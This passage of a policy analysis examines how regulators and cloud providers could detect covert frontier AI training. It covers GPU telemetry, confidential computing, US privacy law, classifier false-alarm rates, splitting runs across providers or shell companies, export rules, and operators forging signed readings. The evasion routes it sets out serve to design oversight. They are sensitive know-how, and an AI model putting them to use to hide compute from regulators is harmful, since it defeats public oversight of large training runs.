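Analysts usually treat a cloud customer as a weak adversary because it controls only its own software, but with pass-through the readings come from that software. A provider could require a monitoring program by contract, but the program would run in an environment the customer controls. To get readings the customer does not control, the provider would have to take them from the power supply, the network or the server's management controller, a small separate computer for maintaining the machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's chips, lists that controller among the routes by which a machine's owner can reach a GPU's settings.

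### Code, data and confidential computing

With access to the customer's code, training data and model parameters, a provider could answer most of the questions that the other levels leave open, including whether a job is training at all and whether it started from parameters that an earlier job produced. According to Heim and colleagues, providers typically design their services so that they cannot inspect or keep this material. Heim and colleagues also consider detecting whether a job keeps rewriting a model's parameters in memory, as training must. This would be less intrusive, but they found no current way for a provider to do it.

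Encryption further limits what a provider can see. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, distinguish data at rest in storage, data in motion over a network, and data in use. Customers have long been able to encrypt the first two, but a processor normally works on readable data, so whoever controls the machine could in principle read its memory. Confidential computing also protects data in use by running the job in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the hardware that even the machine's owner cannot access.

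The provider loses most machine-level readings from a GPU in this mode. Gu and colleagues explain that the design treats the host machine and its administrators as possible attackers, and encrypts data passing between the main processor and the GPU. NVIDIA switches off all performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer information about the data.

Under confidential computing, the provider still knows which chips the customer has and for how long. It can also still shut the job down, because confidential computing does not guarantee that the service stays available. The provider keeps its power readings too. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with and without the protection and found that it had no effect on energy use, apart from some cases in which the chips drew slightly less. Confidential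 computing therefore mainly removes readings that the provider already had trouble collecting, and the provider can still see the bill, the power meter and the volume of traffic between machines.

It is not yet clear how many large training runs will use confidential computing. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered confidential H100s in production, and that the direct links between those chips had no protection. The next generation of chips encrypts these links. On eight of the newer chips, Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company that sells confidential computing, measured a slowdown of 10% to 13% for training and 1% to 3% for well-configured inference. They did not test jobs that span several machines, and every frontier run does. Banks, hospitals and AI companies have good reasons to accept this slowdown, so a regulator could not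 treat the use of confidential computing as a sign of evasion.

The same hardware could also help a regulator. A trusted execution environment can produce a signed statement of what software it has loaded, and Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use this to prove one fact about a job, such as how much compute it used, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use.

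### What a provider may examine and pass on

Lisa Lu's *Compute Monitoring* compares the promises that the three largest cloud companies make about customer data. Amazon promises not to access or use customers' content without their consent, and to disclose it only if the law or a binding order requires it. Microsoft says it denies its staff access by default and builds no backdoors for governments. Google's terms are less explicit and allow it to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

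According to Heim and colleagues, cloud providers already share some records about customers with other companies, to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk, and with governments that make an enforceable request.

In the United States, the main legal limit is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. A private company may search its own systems without a warrant and hand over what it finds. But if it searches mainly to help the government, courts treat it as the government's agent, and the search must meet the constitutional standard. The Supreme Court has set no clear test for this. Lower courts ask, among other things, whether the government compelled the search and whether the company had its own reasons for it.

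The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google had not acted as a government agent when it scanned files for known images, because no statute required it to scan. Lu infers that a rule requiring cloud providers to report training runs they already know about would probably be legally safe, but that a rule requiring them to search customers' models or training data probably would not, because providers don't currently do such searches for their own purposes.

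Most proposals for detecting structuring fall between these cases. Providers collect telemetry for maintenance, which is a business purpose, but searching it for hidden training is harder to justify as one.

A provider that counts as a government agent can still hand over information in which the customer has no reasonable expectation of privacy. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect the phone numbers a person dials, unlike what they say on the call, because the caller gives the numbers to the phone company, which records them for its own business. Lu applies this distinction to cloud computing. The amount of compute a customer bought and the logs of its use are probably unprotected, like the dialled numbers, while content that the customer has encrypted is probably protected. The courts have not decided the point, and the legal scholar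 Orin Kerr has argued that encryption by itself creates no right to privacy.

Second-by-second readings from a chip are harder to classify. They resemble a usage log because they contain no code or data, but a regulator would want them to work out what the customer is doing. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court treated measuring the heat coming off a house as a search. That decision rested mainly on the special protection of the home, which a data centre lacks, so a usage log seems the better comparison.

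The government may look at what a company's employees have already seen, but it may need a warrant to go further, for example to open a file that software flagged and no employee opened. Two federal appeals courts ruled that officials needed a warrant to open such files, and two others ruled that they did not. *Miller*, one of the rulings for the government, relied on a finding that Google's matching was very reliable. A program that estimates whether a customer's job is a training run would have difficulty meeting that standard.

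Providers could ask customers to consent to monitoring in the terms of service. Lu finds the courts divided on whether such terms count as consent. One federal judge accepted a policy that plainly told users the company would assist law enforcement, but not one that mentioned law enforcement only in passing. Specific wording would therefore help, and Heim and colleagues recommend it anyway, so that customers know what a provider collects and why.

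The First Amendment restricts the government's power to compel speech, so it also limits what a reporting rule can demand. Lu thinks courts would accept a duty to report plain facts, such as who ran a job, when, and how much compute it used. They would look more critically at a duty to judge whether a model could serve malicious purposes, which a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required. They would probably strike down a duty to build tools for decrypting customers' data.

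So a US regulator can most safely demand the records that reveal the least about a job. Lu accepts that relying on these records makes monitoring less useful. Other countries have different limits. In the EU, for example, a provider needs a legal basis for each purpose for which it processes personal data.

### Recognizing training from telemetry

A provider normally cannot inspect the contents of a job, so it has to infer from measurements whether the job is training. This is called workload classification. Heim and colleagues cite early programs that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They doubted that accuracy would be as high in commercial clouds, because the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, with similar software and on few kinds of hardware. The experiments also did not include anyone trying to disguise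 a job.

For their June 2026 study, Rahman and Tajdari carried out 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, using machines with at most eight GPUs. Of these runs, 867 were training, some of it disguised, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as video rendering and physics simulations. Once a second, they recorded nine readings from each GPU, including its power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy it was. Taking these readings does not slow the job down.

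They then cut the recordings into windows of 30 seconds and trained a program called a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, to label each window as training or not. They tested it on runs that it had not seen before:

- It labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly (its accuracy).
- It recognized 98.9% of the training windows (its recall).
- It wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other windows as training (its false-positive rate).

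The program also worked on GPU models missing from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari left out each of nine models in turn, and accuracy on the omitted model was always above 99%. Accuracy averaged 95.2% against unfamiliar disguises, but detection fell to 43–87% when the evader knew the classifier.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the defender has a lasting advantage because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and therefore about three times the energy. This is a good reason to expect some trace of training to remain in the readings, but a provider may not be able to recognize it without knowing how many tokens the job has processed.

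The experiments were also tiny compared with frontier training. They took about 117 GPU-hours in all, which a cluster of 32,000 GPUs would use in 13 seconds. The largest machine in the study had eight GPUs, while the smallest cluster that would reach the speed limit in Seferis and Fist's detection procedure has about 1,100. Size may well help the defender, since the program caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several GPUs at once. But tests on eight GPUs can't show how often a cluster of thousands that serves the public would look like training.

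Access to the readings is a bigger concern. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant does not control the host machine, and so cannot interfere with what the provider measures there. With pass-through, the host has no performance readings of the GPU to begin with. A provider that can rely only on its power meters and network switches has a different and smaller set of signals, and the 98.2% does not apply to it. (An evader who owns the hardware could alter the readings themselves, which is a separate problem.)

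### One hidden job in a thousand

In Rahman and Tajdari's data, where about 62% of the runs were training runs, the program was 98.2% accurate, and 97.4% of the windows it labelled as training really were training. Hidden training is presumably very rare among the jobs that a provider's customers describe as something else, so most alarms about those jobs would be false even at the same accuracy.

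Suppose a provider checks 100,000 such jobs and one in 1,000 is hidden training. The program would flag about 99 of the 100 hidden training jobs (98.9%) and about 3,057 of the 99,900 other jobs (3.06%). Only about 3% of the 3,156 flagged jobs would be hidden training.

In general, if p is the share of jobs that are hidden training, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then the share of flagged jobs that are true cases is

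rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

With r = 0.989 and f = 0.0306, the result depends heavily on p:

| Hidden training among the jobs checked | Share of flagged jobs that are true cases | False alarms per true case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 78% | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 31 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 309 |

Nobody knows the real value of p. One in 1,000 is only an illustration, and the true figure could be far lower.

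Better recall would hardly change this. If one job in 1,000 were hidden training and the program caught every such job, still only 3.2% of flagged jobs would be true cases. Lowering the false-positive rate would help more, but it would have to fall to about 0.1%, a thirtieth of the measured rate, before half of the flagged jobs were true cases.

The provider can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the program flags training, but the program will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms than a provider, which would rather not accuse its customers.

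The example also assumes that the error rates hold for whole jobs, although Rahman and Tajdari measured them for 30-second windows. A 30-day job has 86,400 such windows. If a single suspicious window were enough to flag a job, and errors occurred at random, the program would flag more than 95% of innocent jobs within their first 50 minutes. A sensible provider would instead look at the whole record, which would cancel out random errors but not systematic ones, such as those caused by a customer's ordinary work consistently resembling training. The false-positive rate per job could therefore be well below 3% or well above it, and only a trial on real customers' jobs would show which.

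Seferis and Fist assume that inspections are cheap, which matters because there would be so many false alarms. If one job in 1,000 is run by an evader, the study's error rates imply that about 31 of every 32 inspections would be needless. That may be tolerable if the provider checks only very large jobs. With 1,000 such jobs, it would carry out about 32 inspections to find one evader, which would cost almost nothing if each inspection is a phone call.

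The provider can check the answer against records it already holds. For example, a customer who claims to run a public chatbot should have traffic from many users that varies with the time of day. A second test of this kind is valuable because, if it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about half of the jobs that failed both would be true cases. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because an unusual but honest job may look odd in several ways at once.

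Confirming that a flagged customer is evading the rules requires someone to inspect its code or model parameters. Because most alarms are false, this is difficult legally as well as practically. Without the customer's consent, the government would normally need a warrant, which requires probable cause. Courts don't define probable cause as a numerical probability, but an alarm that is wrong 97 times out of 100 is unlikely to be enough by itself. A legislature could authorize inspections on weaker grounds, as it does for some regulated industries, but dozens of innocent companies would then have their most valuable secrets searched for each evader found.

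It is reasonable to assume that inspections are cheap when they involve only questions or checks of existing records, but doubtful for any inspection that could prove what a job was. Statements signed by the hardware might partly solve this problem, since an honest customer could use them to clear itself without revealing its code. Until such statements are routine, a regulator should budget for inspections that take time, require lawyers and mostly find nothing.

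## Linking one customer's accounts across providers

Even if every cloud provider could identify its customers' training jobs and measure their compute without error, a developer could still hide a large run by renting from several providers. If it split a run of 3 × 10^26 operations equally among four providers, each would see a training job of 7.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below a reporting limit of 10^26. No provider would have anything to report, although SB 53 would still require the developer to produce its own documents for the whole run.

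### What separate limits add up to

Let T be the amount of compute above which a provider reports a customer, and k the number of providers the customer uses. The customer can buy exactly T from each provider without triggering a report, so the most that can go unreported is

kT.

If ten providers each apply a reporting limit of 10^26 operations, a customer who splits work among them can use up to 10^27 operations without being reported. If the providers pool their records and someone compares the customer's total with the limit, that maximum falls to 10^26.

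If only m of the k providers pool their records, the pool counts as a single provider. The customer can buy T operations from the pool and another T from each provider outside it, for a total of (k − m + 1)T. With eight of ten providers in the pool, the customer can still buy 3 × 10^26 operations without being reported.

Using several names has the same effect as using several providers. In general, the most that can go unreported is gT, where g is the number of groups of accounts that nobody has connected with one another. For a customer with one account at each of ten providers:

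| What the providers do | Unconnected groups (g) | Most that can go unreported, if T = 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| No provider shares records | 10 | 10^27 |
| Eight of the ten pool their records | 3 | 3 × 10^26 |
| All ten pool, but the customer uses four names that nobody has connected | 4 | 4 × 10^26 |
| All ten pool, and someone has connected every account | 1 | 10^26 |

These figures are upper bounds, because an evader may not find ten providers with spare chips, and some ways of splitting a run cost more than others.

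A regulator could also do without pooling and lower each provider's limit to T/g, where g is the number of unconnected accounts the evader chooses to use. To be sure of detecting a run of 10^26 operations, every provider would have to report accounts that reach 10^25 if the run is spread over ten accounts, or 10^24 if it is spread over a hundred. The lower limit would cover many customers who owe no report, and the regulator would have to guess g in advance.

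### How many providers there are

If providers don't pool their records, each additional provider raises the ceiling on how much compute an evader can use without being reported. That ceiling therefore depends heavily on Seferis and Fist's assumption that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.

Four of the five companies that own most AI chips, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, run large public clouds. Smaller specialist firms, often called neoclouds, buy AI chips, mostly from Nvidia, and rent them out. CoreWeave and Nebius are two of the best known.

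Some much less prominent providers now have enough chips for a run at the American threshold. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that in December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so with 15,000 of them running at 40% of peak speed, this one customer could reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 86 days.

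That provider and the four large clouds make five. CoreWeave and Nebius almost certainly have as much capacity, which makes seven. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent also run large clouds. So "fewer than ten" is probably already wrong for runs of 10^26 operations, though it may still hold for the largest runs.

The assumption also relies on the wrong count of providers. kT depends on how many can host a piece of the run, which needs far fewer chips than the whole. Tan describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the family that includes the B200) in an Indonesian data centre. Tan considers this enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too little to train a new one. That comparison is fair for the largest runs, but the gap is much smaller for a run at the legal threshold. At 40% of peak speed, 2,300 B200s perform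 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so seven rentals of that size would pass 10^26.

The chips that the five largest owners don't hold are equivalent to about 4.6 million H100s, enough for nearly 900 such rentals. There are certainly far fewer than 900 separate providers offering these chips, but a run of this size would still be possible unless there were fewer than seven.

How providers sell capacity may restrict an evader more than how many providers there are. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years. When chips are scarce, a customer who wants a few thousand of them for three months, from several providers at once, may find none available. But a regulator cannot count on this obstacle to last, because it depends on the market.

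### Who the customer is

A know-your-customer check starts with the account holder. A provider can compare a person's name with an identity document, but a company's registered name may reveal nothing about its owners. In a thorough check, the provider therefore also asks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, whether directly or through other companies.

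Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal borrowed this approach from banking. They summarized it for the Commerce Department that December in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023). Providers would verify the identity of every customer above a set amount of compute, watch for fraud and evasion, and restrict access where they found a risk to national security. Heim and Egan wanted a high threshold so that the checks would affect few companies. But a customer who splits a run to stay below the threshold also avoids the identity check, so the checks have to start much lower to catch structuring.

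How much a check reveals depends on how the accounts are related:

- **Subsidiaries.** If a developer rents through two subsidiaries, both have the same parent, and a provider that asks for the parent will normally find it. Two different providers will each find it too, but neither learns about the other account unless they compare notes.
- **Shell companies.** Someone who wants to stay hidden can put a company in another person's name. Tan lists anonymous shell companies among the ways foreign customers could get around controls on cloud computing, along with private networks that hide where a user is. A provider can ask for ownership documents, but it has no power to investigate whether they are true.
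- **Resellers.** Some companies buy capacity wholesale and rent it out again, so the provider's bill carries the reseller's name. A reseller with a hundred small customers may look like one very large customer, while an evader who buys through three resellers looks like none at all. The provider can tell the difference only if the reseller checks its own customers and passes the results on.
- **Partners.** Two independent companies may agree to train one model together. They have no owner in common, so even a perfect ownership check will not connect them. The evidence would be in their contracts and messages, which the provider does not see.

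Any ownership test also needs a threshold, and the Commerce Department has used at least two. Its January 2024 proposal on cloud customers defined a beneficial owner as someone who holds at least 25% of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. In September 2025, the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, used 50% in its rule *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*. The US restricts a list of foreign companies from buying certain technology, and the rule extended those restrictions to any company at least half owned by "one or more" companies on the list. The rule added listed companies' shares together, so two of them holding 25% each would meet the threshold.

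An owner can split a holding to stay below a limit, just as a customer can split compute, and adding up the shares addresses this. Tan writes that China responded to the 50% rule, and to American tariffs, with sweeping limits on rare earth exports, and that both governments then backed down for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, subject to extension.

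Providers probably know more about large customers than small ones, because they check whether a buyer can pay before supplying thousands of chips. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts that providers are likely to collect some customer information, particularly at large scale. It calls this "informal awareness" and considers it no substitute for structured verification. An evader who divides a run into smaller pieces attracts less of this scrutiny, so the assumption that providers know who their customers are is weakest for those who split their work the most.

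### Why providers do not pool their records

To combine records, Heim and Egan recommended that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on how much compute American providers have contracted to each region, including compute below the reporting threshold. They also recommended requiring providers to share information on customers approaching the threshold.

Providers could report the regional figures with little effort, since they already have them. A sudden rise in small rentals from one country might suggest structuring, as Heim and Egan say, but a popular new chatbot could cause the same rise, and the totals do not identify anyone.

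Sharing the names of customers who approach the threshold T would be more useful, but that depends on what counts as "approaching." Suppose providers share a customer's name once the customer has used s operations. A customer who stays below s at each of k providers can use up to ks operations in total without being noticed. If ten providers start sharing at half the threshold, that total is still 5T. Bringing it down to T would require providers to share names at T/k, which is a tenth of the threshold when there are ten providers.

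Competition law is one reason for cloud providers to be careful about sharing customer records. A list of who buys how much from whom would help them avoid competing for each other's customers. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court held that makers of cardboard boxes had broken the law by telling one another, on request, the latest price each had charged a particular customer. A compute register would be less risky because it would not need prices, but the amounts each named customer buys are still commercially sensitive.

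Heim and Egan suggest that information could flow one way, from providers to the government. A government office would then add up each customer's compute across providers, and no provider would see a rival's records. Cash reporting in the United States already works roughly like this. A bank adds up the cash transactions it knows one person has made with it in a day, but not those at other banks. All banks report to the same Treasury office, which can compare the reports. Since 2001, Congress has also protected banks from liability when they share suspicions of money laundering with one another, so a legislature can remove much of the obstacle to sharing between providers.

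The second difficulty is confidentiality. A developer's monthly compute totals give a good idea of when its next model will be ready and how large it will be. Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models and also rent machines to other developers, so a shared register could reveal a developer's plans to its competitors.

To limit what providers learn, Heim and Egan propose private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. Providers could then discover that a customer close to the threshold with one of them also used a lot of compute with another. Related methods can add up amounts for the matching entries. However, the method only finds identical entries, so it misses a customer who appears under a different company name on each list. The privacy protection also makes it harder for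 anyone to notice the connection by looking.

Jurisdiction is the hardest obstacle to remove. One government cannot easily force a foreign provider to hand over customer records, and each provider outside the pool adds another T under the formula above. If twelve providers could host part of a run and nine of them share records with the US government, the pool and the three other providers together leave room for 4T. Heim and Egan warn that acting alone could also push customers toward less regulated countries, which would increase the share of computing outside the pool. They recommend working with other governments, but Tan expects countries that host data centres to object to American customer checks because the checks would cost them business and extend US authority over infrastructure on their soil.

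A pooled register would also include some routine uses of several clouds. Large developers often rent from several providers to get enough chips or a better price, and big clouds rent from neoclouds. Unless the register distinguishes the compute a provider rents from other clouds from the compute its customers use, it could count the same chips twice. Any accounting system has such problems, and a regulator could solve them with common definitions, but nobody has yet had to write them for compute.

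### The 2024 proposal and the Remote Access Security Act

The Commerce Department came closest to a general duty to identify cloud customers in January 2024, when it proposed a rule that would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Each provider would have reported on its own customers, so the rule would have improved identity records without adding up any customer's compute across providers.

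The identity checks were based mainly on an order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reports on AI training were based on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The proposal had created no binding duty by June 2026, when CNAS wrote that cloud providers had "no binding obligation to verify their customers or share that information with the government."

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, takes a different approach and would extend export controls to remote access by changing the definition of an export. These controls apply to goods, software and technology that leave the country, and a customer abroad who rents an American chip receives none of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity was outside its rules and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final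 Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Tan explains that this would give the Bureau power over rentals from data centres both in the United States and abroad. If the Bureau issued regulations, providers would have to verify that buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed, and could face civil and criminal penalties. The House passed a first version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. A revised version had passed the House by May 2026 but had not become law.

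### The export rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department used its existing powers over chips to put a narrower restriction into effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which applies at once while the agency takes comments. It restricts the supply of advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely provide "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China, in another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau.

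An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into such a data centre. Morrison Foerster explain that the same applies to anyone who later re-exports the chips or transfers them within a country, and to a data centre that begins to serve such customers after receiving its chips. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions."

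The limit is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be about seven times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 about 45 times.

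A limit of 750 H100s is very low compared with the reporting thresholds. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The US government has already adopted a limit close to the one Seferis and Fist's procedure needs, which is equivalent to about 1,100 H100s, but it did so for a different purpose and only for certain customers. Because total processing performance (TPP) measures capacity, a provider can check it before a job begins, without working out what the chips are doing.

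The limit also applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose networks let them pool machines, share work and copy data so that they operate as one facility. A digital connection between the sites can be enough, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several connected buildings.

But the rule does not add up capacity that a customer rents from unconnected operators. A customer that rented just under the limit from each of ten operators would have about 7,500 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations in 13 months if the pieces could work together or follow one another. This is the same kT total as before, with T measuring capacity instead of operations. Two operators' data centres might conceivably count as linked if a customer ran one job across both, but neither operator would necessarily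 know about it, and the licence duty depends on knowledge. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an operator cannot avoid the duty simply by not asking, but it is still unlikely to learn what its customer does elsewhere.

Law firms also differ in how they describe whose use counts toward the total. Morrison Foerster refers to compute provided "to or for companies" from the restricted countries, which suggests that a data centre adds all of them together. Wiley's alert refers to compute provided to "an entity", which suggests that it counts each customer separately. If a data centre adds together all its customers from restricted countries, it only has to know which country each one comes from, not which customers belong together. An evader would then gain nothing by splitting an account among several Chinese companies. A compute reporting rule cannot easily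 copy this method, because it applies to all developers and so has no such group to add up.

Whether the limit covers a company depends on where its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, is headquartered. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese. The Bureau already applied a similar test to chip shipments. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that in May the Bureau confirmed that a licence requirement from November 2023 applies to such companies' subsidiaries wherever they operate.

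The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone from the restricted countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. Finding out whether two customers have the same ultimate parent mainly involves the same tracing of ownership. But a data centre can comply once it has established that the parent is in France, for example, and need not record the parent in a form that other providers could match. If the Bureau required a standard identifier for the ultimate parent, the same check could help a regulator add up compute across providers.

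The rule is still a licensing rule. It determines who may supply chips for whose use, and it does not require anyone to report a training run or calculate the operations used for a model. It does not cover an American developer who splits a run among ten American clouds, or a Chinese company that rents from a data centre in the United States, since the Bureau's summary confines the restriction to overseas data centres. Tan notes that the Bureau has few tools for the Chinese company's case because selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if its parent is foreign. The Remote Access Security Act would fill that gap.

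One exception to the licence requirement covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. To rely on it, a data centre would need to know what its customer is doing. Companies also train recommender systems on AI chips, so the data centre would have the same trouble telling workloads apart as a provider looking for hidden training. Here, though, the customer has a reason to supply evidence.

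The rule may also have prompted a private form of pooling. According to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, the news site The Information reported in late November that Nvidia had begun requiring neoclouds to list their customers and each customer's capacity needs before receiving chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement, so its details are uncertain.

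If the report is right, Nvidia now receives customer names from many competing clouds, which don't have to share those names with each other. Nvidia could use the lists to notice a customer seeking capacity from several clouds. However, the lists would show planned capacity, not what customers later used, and would contain only the names that customers gave. Nvidia also has no duty to look for structuring or to tell a regulator about it. The reported requirement applies to neoclouds and does not cover the chips that Google and Amazon design and rent out through their own clouds.

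## Providers and hardware owners that cannot be trusted

Most records that could reveal structuring come from companies that earn money from the customers they would report. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of ways to check outsourced computation, warns that operators handling sensitive work may be tempted, for financial or ideological reasons, to break a customer's trust. A regulator that relies on these operators takes a similar risk.

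### Four kinds of provider

Seferis and Fist's detection procedure assumes that every provider is honest and diligent, meaning that it records what it can, checks who its customers are and files its reports. Such a provider causes no failures in the cloud-based threat model, but it still faces false alarms and legal limits on what it may examine.

An honest but careless provider keeps poor records. It might delete the logs of finished jobs after a few months, or accept a shell company's documents without reading them. The measurements it keeps are reliable, but its identity checks and running totals for each customer are not. Minimum record-keeping rules, backed by audits, would fix much of this. Until then, an evader can look for the provider that makes the most mistakes.

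A commercially reluctant provider sends accurate bills but avoids learning anything that could cost it a customer. A contract for 15,000 chips can be worth more than $1 billion, so the provider has good reason to accept a customer's weak explanation. Every step that relies on the provider's judgement then fails, including deciding whether a job might be training and whether to inspect it. Billing records are more reliable, because falsifying an invoice is fraud and judging a customer leniently is not. A regulator that expects reluctance should therefore ask for each customer's total compute rather than a list of suspicious jobs. US law also makes totals the easiest information to demand.

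A colluding provider falsifies its records, perhaps because the evader pays it or owns it, or because its government tells it to. Identity checks, measurements and reports then all fail. Pooling doesn't help much. A customer can hide at most one reporting limit's worth of compute at each honest provider outside the pool, but it can use a colluding provider's full capacity unseen, because that provider never reports. A colluding provider with 32,000 H100s could hide an entire 90-day run of 10^26 operations, and the evader would not need to split it.

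Regulators cannot easily tell from outside whether a provider is diligent, careless or complicit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using the duty to report as a test. A provider should notice a violation on its own machines before an outside inspector does, so a failure to report it would suggest complicity. But a careless provider would also fail to report, as would a diligent one if the violation was well disguised. A failure to report is therefore a good reason to investigate a provider, but not enough to show that it colluded.

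### Developers that own their machines

Google and Meta are among the largest owners of AI chips, and both train their own models. When a developer trains on its own machines, there is no provider between it and the regulator to identify the customer or add up the bills, so the developer takes all the measurements itself.

Such a developer has little reason to split its work to stay under a reporting threshold, since no outsider can notice a large run. Executive Order 14110 covered this case by requiring reports of large clusters, but that requirement ended when the order was revoked.

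A hardware operator can disguise training much more easily than a cloud tenant can. To make training look like inference, a tenant has to change the job until the physical readings look different, which usually takes extra time or compute. Rahman and Tajdari point out that an operator controls the machine's whole software stack, including the program that collects the readings. The operator can therefore train in the ordinary way and send the regulator false numbers.

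A classifier's accuracy on disguised jobs does not show how well a regulator could detect an operator that forges its readings. The extra energy that training needs can expose an operator only if someone else measures it. A tenant that colludes with its provider is in as strong a position as an operator, even though it owns no hardware.

### What would make a reading trustworthy

Rahman and Tajdari name three safeguards that a regulator would need before it could rely on readings from an operator's chips:

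- **A protected sensor.** The monitoring program must read the chip's counters by a route that the operator cannot alter.
- **A signed record.** The chip signs each reading with a key built into the hardware, so that nobody can change it on the way to the regulator. Each signature must also cover a fresh number, or the operator could send old readings again.
- **Verified monitoring software.** The hardware must confirm that the operator has not swapped the monitoring program for one that labels everything as inference.

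Signing and software verification are already commercially available. Nvidia's H100 has keys fused into the chip at manufacture, and it checks its firmware's signature when it starts. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how a trusted execution environment produces a signed statement of what software it has loaded. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of each layer as it loads, and signs the list with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The user then checks the signature, its freshness and the fingerprints. The cloud operator cannot forge this statement, but the user has to trust the chip maker instead.

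According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon both sell isolated computing environments, but neither extends them to its hosted AI model services.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) states that there is not yet a tamper-resistant way to read a chip's counters, or monitoring firmware that can prove it is genuine. Without these, an operator could obtain a valid signature on a false reading. Signed statements also cover only the machines and jobs that the operator chooses to show. Baker and colleagues point out that a regulator needs assurance that the set of statements is complete as well as authentic, since an operator could otherwise delete the statement for a hidden run.

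The track record of secure hardware gives little reason to trust a new protected sensor straight away. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features.

How much security is enough depends on the attacker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes three tiers:

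- Ordinary companies would mostly attack firmware and software, and existing techniques can in principle stop them.
- Well-funded groups outside government could also attack selected chips physically, for example by disturbing the voltage.
- States could edit individual chips in a laboratory. Doing this to thousands would be impractical, so the greater danger is a backdoor added at the factory.

The paper concludes that hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces an inspector can find. That standard is sensible for a company subject to the regulator's courts, because the traces would be evidence of deliberate evasion. It does less to deter an operator whose own government protects it.

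### Evidence that does not come from the provider

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each could in principle check compliance without the others. Baker and colleagues designed the layers for agreements between rival states, where chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users might all collude on a government's orders. A national regulator checking a domestic company has an easier task, since it can usually trust the chip maker and can demand documents.

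In either setting, the regulator has to rule out undeclared clusters as well as undeclared work on known ones. An evader will choose whichever is easier to hide, so strong checks on known data centres achieve little if secret ones are easy to build. Chip registries and inspections help with the secret ones.

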